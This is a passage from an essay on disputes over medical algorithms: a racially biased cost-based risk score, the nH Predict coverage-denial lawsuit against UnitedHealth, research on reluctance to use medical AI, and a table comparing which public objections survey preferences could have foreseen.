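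Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the score, to stop using it unless the company could show that it was not discriminatory. The score's maker also worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

A federal rule issued in 2024 went further, banning health-care providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through software that supports decisions about care. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking inputs alone would not have exposed this flaw, which lay in what the score predicted. Narayanan and colleagues make the same point about the liver score, whose publicity included a detailed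 description of the patient information it used.

No one at the hospitals had to choose between a Black patient and a white one, so there was no dilemma to put in a survey. Surveys could not have revealed the disparity, though they could have predicted that people would be angry once they knew about it, since few openly support distributing care by race.

### Software and coverage denials

Another dispute concerns nH Predict, a UnitedHealth subsidiary's software for estimating how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or similar place after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They said the company had used the estimates to cut off payment for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the software guides staff but does not make coverage decisions.

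The lawsuit alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients challenged were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. The first figure covers only appealed denials, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so it can't establish the 90% error rate that critics often cite. At these rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. If the figures are right, they suggest that the appeals process corrected few mistakes because so few people used it.

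In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. UnitedHealth had written in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether software had replaced them.

Lawmakers have concentrated on who makes the decision. Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans, have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a suitable health professional review denials on medical grounds. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make such decisions, and a similar Arizona law took effect in July 2026. These laws offer patients little protection if reviewers approve the software's estimate in a few seconds instead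 of reading each case carefully.

The families wanted the insurer to honour its promise, and they wanted a person to consider their relatives' condition. They were not objecting to a ranking of patients, so knowing whether the public prefers to save the young, the fit or the larger group would not have helped anyone predict the lawsuit.

### Reluctance to use medical AI

People also preferred a human in research on whether they want medical AI at all. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered university students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, and 26% when a computer would. Signing up was a real choice, so hypothetical bias can't explain the difference.

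In further experiments, most of them hypothetical, the researchers traced the reluctance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unusual about a patient. People were less reluctant when the researchers described the software as tailored to the individual, or when a doctor made the final decision with the software's help. This fits the complaints about the liver score and nH Predict from patients who felt that nobody had looked at their case.

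The idea that people resist medical algorithms does not fit so well with what they have done since. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The figure is the company's own and covers everything from diet tips to test results, but even a small part of it would be a lot of use.

Both findings can be true because the students chose between a computer and a doctor, while someone with a rash at midnight is choosing between a chatbot, a search engine and waiting. Patients can also ignore a chatbot's answer. With the liver score and coverage denials, an institution uses software to make a decision the patient can't refuse. As with driverless taxis, wide use is weak evidence of how people will react when they have no choice.

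The study therefore did better at identifying what bothers people than at forecasting how many would use medical AI. The technology has also changed. In 2019 no computer could discuss a patient's symptoms as well as chatbots now can, so the students who turned down an automated stress test were not judging that kind of tool.

### Which complaints were about the trade-off

Sorting the objections shows where dilemma answers were useful and where they weren't.

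| Dispute | Objection to who came first | Other objections | Could dilemma answers have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Older patients ahead of younger ones | Hidden calculation, an error about cancer, no override or appeal | The first objection, once someone knew whom the score favoured |
| Heart queue | Adults ahead of children | Much longer waits for children | Yes |
| Stanford vaccines | Low-exposure staff ahead of front-line doctors | A missing location score, secrecy, no correction before release | Only if the survey had asked about exposure |
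| Cost-based risk score | None stated as a rule | Unequal treatment by race, through a poor measure of need | The anger, but not the flaw |
| nH Predict | None | Alleged use of software in place of doctors, wrong denials, few appeals | No |

Stated preferences have a better record here than with car crashes, probably because a kidney survey and a transplant list involve the same options and some of the same facts about each person. The Swiss survey and votes were similar in this way. When a medical system ranks people, it makes sense to ask the public how it should rank them.

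But most of the complaints in the table would remain even if everyone agreed on the ranking. A patient can accept that the sickest should come first and still be furious that a formula measured sickness badly, or that nobody would explain her score. Fixing these problems requires audits, published criteria and a working appeals process, which a survey of preferences can't replace.

Survey answers would be more useful alongside a trial run of the formula. Before the liver system started, its developers used data on past patients to simulate who would have received a liver under three possible scores (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). They could have compared the ages of those who did and didn't receive a liver in the simulation with what the public considers fair. This would have taken little extra work and could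 have revealed a problem before any patient lost a place in the queue.
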